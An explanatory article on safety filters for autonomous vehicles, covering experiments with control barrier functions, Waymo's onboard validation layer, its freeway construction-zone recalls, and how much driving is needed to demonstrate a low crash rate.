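A filter can't protect a pedestrian whom the sensors miss. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at the robotaxi company Waymo, says that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." If the sensors detect the pedestrian but place her 3 metres too far away, the car has 3 metres less room than the filter calculates. Physical tests of filters seldom measure such errors, because in most of them the car finds its position with a precise satellite receiver or an overhead camera, and the lane or the obstacle often exists only in software.

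Errors in estimating tyre grip are easier to study. The friction coefficient μ is the largest force a tyre can exert along the road, divided by the load it carries. With μ = 0.92, a car can brake at about 9 m/s² and stop from 50 km/h in 10.7 metres. With μ = 0.72, it needs 13.7 metres, so a filter that assumes 0.92 lets the car start braking 3 metres too late.

The track filter of Sahin and colleagues takes the friction coefficient μ as an input, so they could test it with wrong values. In simulation, with the correct value, the car stayed between the track edges in all 30 trials at every level of μ from 0.52 to 1.32. Errors of about 0.1 did no harm. At a true μ of 0.92, with an error of 0.2, the car crossed the edge in 40% of trials when the filter assumed too little grip and in 43% when it assumed too much. With an error of 0.3 in either direction, the car left the track in about 90% of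 trials.

Assuming too little grip can be dangerous because the filter intervenes as if the tyres were about to slide, and these corrections can take a car with better grip off the track. On a more slippery surface, though, assuming too much grip is much worse. At a true μ of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73% of trials, compared with 17% for assuming 0.52. The simulated driver was deliberately reckless and left the track every time without the filter, so these rates describe driving at the limit of grip rather than ordinary urban driving.

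Delay is a separate problem, as the late brakes on Alan and colleagues' truck showed. In *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Vörös and colleagues (2026) simulated a car at 10 m/s whose steering has a lag of 0.3 seconds, so it completes 63% of a requested change in that time. A barrier filter designed for instant steering kept a car that steered instantly in the safe set, but the car with the lag left it.

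Their remedy is to apply the barrier condition to a predicted state instead of the present one:

x̂ = x + ξ·ẋ

Here x is the car's offset from the centre of the lane and its heading, ẋ is their rate of change, and ξ is the lag. If the car is drifting sideways at 1 m/s, the filter treats it as 30 centimetres further over than it is. In the simplified model, the predicted state x̂ follows the same equations as a car without lag, so the original barrier works again. The car provably stays safe if both its present and predicted states are safe at the start. This condition leaves a smaller set of acceptable starting states, which shrinks further as the lag grows. The designer must also know the lag, and the method has so far been tested only in a simulation of a straight lane at constant speed.

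Other road users can break a safety filter's assumptions faster than the car can brake. Suppose a filter guarantees a two-second gap at 20 m/s, which is 40 metres, and a driver from the next lane cuts in 15 metres ahead. The gap drops to 0.75 seconds at once. The proof of forward invariance requires the margin to change continuously, but the cut-in makes it jump from positive to negative. The filter can then only restore the gap, with no guarantee of safety if the new car in front brakes in the meantime.

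Guarantees of this kind have failed in live traffic. In *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, Gunter, Nice and colleagues used a barrier function to enforce a minimum time gap behind the vehicle in front. It supervised an ordinary speed controller that was unsafe by itself. Over two months, the team collected 1.9 hours of data with the barrier function and controller running together, mostly on freeways, and the car's radar recorded gaps below the guaranteed minimum.

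### Lane keeping on a test track

Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, tested a barrier filter on a full-size car at city speeds. The constraint requires all four corners of the car to stay inside the lane. The permitted combinations of offset and heading form a region with sharp corners, which this type of barrier cannot use, so the team fitted an ellipse inside it. With the dimensions of their car and lane, a car pointing straight ahead could be 85 centimetres off centre before touching the lane edge, but the ellipse allows only 60.

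A person drove the car at a steady 6, 8 or 10 m/s (22 to 36 km/h) on an open area of tarmac closed to traffic. Once the car reached its set speed, the computer generated a 3.5-metre-wide virtual lane around it. The driver couldn't see this lane and tried to steer out of it. The filter checked the steering 200 times per second and replaced the driver's command when necessary.

The car stayed in the lane at all three speeds, and its sideways acceleration remained below 2 m/s², so the corrections were fairly gentle. It left the ellipse slightly in places, so strictly speaking, forward invariance failed. The team noticed a delay between the wheels turning and the car turning, probably caused by the tyres and flexibility in the steering, neither of which is in the filter's model. The lane limit still held because the ellipse was smaller than it needed to be, which left room for the error.

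A margin of a few tens of centimetres was enough, which is encouraging for filter design. But the error will not always be so small, and Vörös and colleagues expect to need a model of the tyres and steering at higher speeds. There was also no other traffic, and the nominal actions came from a human instead of a learned policy.

Two other tests went closer to the limits of the car. *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (2025) tested a barrier filter on a full-size vehicle in a figure-of-eight manoeuvre, and notes that earlier barrier work on cars had dealt only with simple driving. Sahin and colleagues had a professional driver try to leave a marked corridor on a dry track. Their filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time the car was moving, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction.

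They also repeated part of the friction test on the real car. The surface had a μ of 0.92, and the car stayed in the corridor each time they gave the filter a value from 0.80 to 1.00. In simulation, failures had begun at 0.72 and 1.12, which they did not try on the track. Their constraint applies only to the car's centre of gravity, so nearly half of the car could be over the line without counting as a violation. Because a neural network supplies the safe set, they describe it as uncertified and rely on the test results.

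### From simulation to small cars

None of those tests used a learned driving policy. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) took policies learned in a simulator and ran them without further training on physical cars 22 centimetres long, about one-eighteenth of full size. The policies were trained with penalties for colliding, leaving the lane or coming too close to doing either, but they have no filter or hard constraint.

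The team trained three policies on an intersection and tested them on a larger map with ramps and a motorway loop. They ran each policy three times from each of three sets of starting positions, for 27 runs per environment. Each run had three cars and lasted 18 seconds. They added a digital twin as a step between the simulator and the lab. This was a more detailed simulation based on recordings of the real cars, with imperfect sensors and controls.

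| Environment | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Distance outside the lane per 100 m | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.37 | 46.0 m | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 38.8 m | 0.77 m/s |
| Physical cars | 4.49 | 41.1 m | 0.73 m/s |

Collisions were twelve times as frequent on the physical cars as in the simulator. At these speeds, the three small cars together cover about 40 metres per run, equivalent to about 720 metres for full-size cars. That works out to roughly one collision in every six or seven simulated runs, but nearly two in every physical run. An earlier attempt with five physical cars had so many collisions that the team used three instead.

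The increase in collisions has more than one cause. In the simulator, the policy controls the car directly, while in the digital twin and the physical cars, an extra controller follows the path the policy plans. This controller probably explains why lane keeping improved slightly even as collisions became more frequent. Collisions roughly doubled from the twin to the physical cars, the only step that keeps the control system the same. Some of that increase could be chance, because the results varied widely between runs.

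A tenfold rise would matter less if a filter checked each action, but the same motor delays and position errors would also affect the filter. The lab would be a good place to test this, since Xu and Alrifaee helped run this benchmark and also developed the Backup-Horizon filter.

### A virtual cyclist and a real car

*Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Developing and Evaluating VRU Safety* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full combination. VRU stands for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The US Department of Transportation funded the project at Ohio State University. A learned policy decides five times per second whether to stay in the lane or change lanes to the left or right. A controller with a high-order barrier function then carries out the decision, correcting the steering 100 times per second.

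In one simulated scene, the planner wrongly directs the car to merge into a lane occupied by a cyclist. The car hits the cyclist when it uses an ordinary path-following controller, but with the barrier it moves around the cyclist and then returns to its path. The barrier calculation took an average of 0.66 milliseconds, so computing time was not a problem. But these are individual demonstrations, with no violation rate over many trials, and the learned policy and the barrier never ran together on a real car.

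The project also trained a policy to brake for pedestrians without a barrier function. It braked from 15 m/s and stopped before the crosswalk, both in simulation and in a test that connected real control hardware to a simulated car. The team then decided against putting the policy on the real vehicle, partly because the test area was too small and it had no hard-coded safety rules.

The vehicle itself ran a conventional path-following controller. It drove in an empty open space while a computer reproduced its movements in a virtual street with a cyclist in the way. The real car changed lanes around the virtual cyclist and deviated slightly from the planned path, which the team attributes mainly to satellite positioning errors. This is a good way to test dangerous situations because a mistake injures nobody. It tests the car's real steering and brakes, but not whether its sensors would have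 detected the cyclist.

Gunter, Bunting and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller*, ran a learned controller on a real vehicle with a barrier function supervising it, as in the simulated experiments. This goes further than a test with a human driver on a test track, but it is much less demanding than a left turn across pedestrians and oncoming traffic.

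### What Waymo says about its onboard checks

Waymo, which operates thousands of driverless cars, describes something resembling a safety filter. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), a large neural network combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do, and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer then verifies the trajectories. Waymo uses reinforcement learning to train the driving system in a simulator, where exploration endangers nobody.

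Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as "a hard backstop" if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.

That phrase does not mean that the layer provides a hard constraint, a condition proved to hold at every step. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned check can accept a dangerous plan. To offer a guarantee, Waymo would have to prove a limit on the check's errors, or state a model of the car and other road users under which every accepted plan is safe. The two articles contain neither such a proof nor such a model.

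It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to the December article, the network that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the planner and the layer rely on the same list of detected objects, both will miss any pedestrian the list omits. The layer would still be useful for catching bad plans based on good data.

Waymo does not disclose whether the layer uses barrier functions, reachable sets, a safe-distance formula or something else. It also does not disclose the maximum braking assumed for other drivers, what the car does after a rejection, or how often rejections happen. An intervention rate, like the one Xu and colleagues report for their filter, would be especially informative. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the layer prevents a crash every day or hardly ever acts.

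The company discloses more about how it decides to release software. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* argues that no single measure can establish safety. It describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant updates, new service areas and new vehicles, and the internal boards that review the results. These criteria cover the whole driving system, so they don't provide the missing details about the layer.

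### The argument for end-to-end driving

Some of Waymo's competitors, including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, are instead developing end-to-end systems, according to Axios. In these systems, one neural network takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering commands. The companies say their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. The hope is that more data and better models will lead to driverless cars sooner than years of engineering separate parts would.

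The technical case for this is reasonable. Any hand-written rule can be wrong or too strict, as the fixed barriers that froze Li and colleagues' simulated car showed. A list of detected objects also discards information, such as which way a pedestrian is looking, that a network might use from the original image. Waymo accepts part of this argument. It has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, and says the change lets its system learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors".

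Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the company's scale. A filter needs positions and speeds to calculate a margin, and a network that goes directly from pixels to steering doesn't have to produce them. Waymo's network can learn end to end, but it also outputs objects and a map of the road, which the validation layer can use.

A company could combine learning with checking by running an end-to-end policy and calculating positions separately for a filter, but it would have to build and maintain a second perception system. Axios notes that Waymo's stance also suits its commercial interests, since high safety requirements favour the company with the most experience, and that Waymo's lead does not settle the debate.

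### Few injuries, but closed lanes

According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million km) through June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026).

Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly broken a simple rule by driving into highway construction zones. In June 2026, the company recalled more than 3,800 of them after at least 13 such cases, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some of the cars had driven past ramp closure signs.

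On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after several had entered another construction closure. Fortune reported that one also tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Waymo then issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The first covered 4,488 cars and came after cars had entered closed lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final fix for that fault when it filed the recall (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

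Many of the filters in the earlier sections would also have let a car enter an empty closed lane, because the car has plenty of room to stop and meets every condition on distance and braking. Only the closure forbids the trajectory, and the car has to recognise it from signs, cones or a person's gestures. A check against traffic law should cover this, but only if its data include the closure. Waymo has not explained publicly whether its layer missed the closures, lacked a suitable rule or had some other fault.

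Gestures are particularly difficult, and a car can encounter them on any city street where a person is directing traffic. Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images using general knowledge, to understand signals such as a police officer's gestures. Waymo says these models are too slow for real-time control, so they only provide hints to the faster driving system.

The crash record and the record of closed-lane entries are compatible, because entering a closed lane affects crash statistics only if the car hits something. A low injury rate is therefore little reassurance to a road worker who relies on the lane being empty. Two dozen or so incidents in a year are also weak evidence against a crash rate measured over hundreds of millions of kilometres.

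Neither record isolates the effect of the validation layer. The low crash rate might be mainly due to better sensors, detailed maps, a good planner or the choice of streets. Comparing crash rates with the layer on and off would measure its effect but put the public at risk. A safer method would be to save every trajectory the layer rejects, replay them all in simulation and count how many end in a crash. Waymo has the simulator for this but gives no such count in its accounts of the layer.

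### How many kilometres are enough

Suppose crashes happen independently, at an average rate of r per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is then

e^(−r·n)

This probability falls to 5% when r·n is about 3. After n kilometres without a crash, the true rate is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the 115 km that Xu and colleagues simulated on a recorded roundabout, the limit is one collision per 38 km. The rule also applies to time, so if Gunter and colleagues had observed no short gaps in their 1.9 hours, they could have ruled out only rates above 1.6 per hour. Another test by the same group, *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?* (Gunter, Nice and colleagues, 2025), collected 1.17 hours of car-following data, which is also far too little to establish a low rate by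 counting. Such tests are much more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none.

The American average is about one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. To show that a car does at least as well, a developer needs about 2.4 million km of driving without such a crash. One car averaging 40 km/h would take almost seven years of continuous driving to cover that distance. Waymo's cars, which drive millions of miles a week, cover it in days.

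A car whose true crash rate is half the human one would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 crashes over 2.4 million km and have only a 22% chance of avoiding them all. After one crash the test can continue, but the required distance rises to about 3.8 million km. Most research groups will never drive that far, so their case for a filter has to rest on its proof and on measurements of whether its assumptions hold.

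The calculation also assumes that the car, its software and the roads stay the same. A major software update may change the crash rate, so kilometres driven before it are weaker evidence about the cars on the road today. Kilometres on quiet streets also provide little evidence about rare situations. To estimate how often a car fails at construction closures, it is more useful to count the closures it encounters than the kilometres it drives. If it handled 300 varied and representative closures without a mistake, the rule of three would put its failure rate at closures below 1%.
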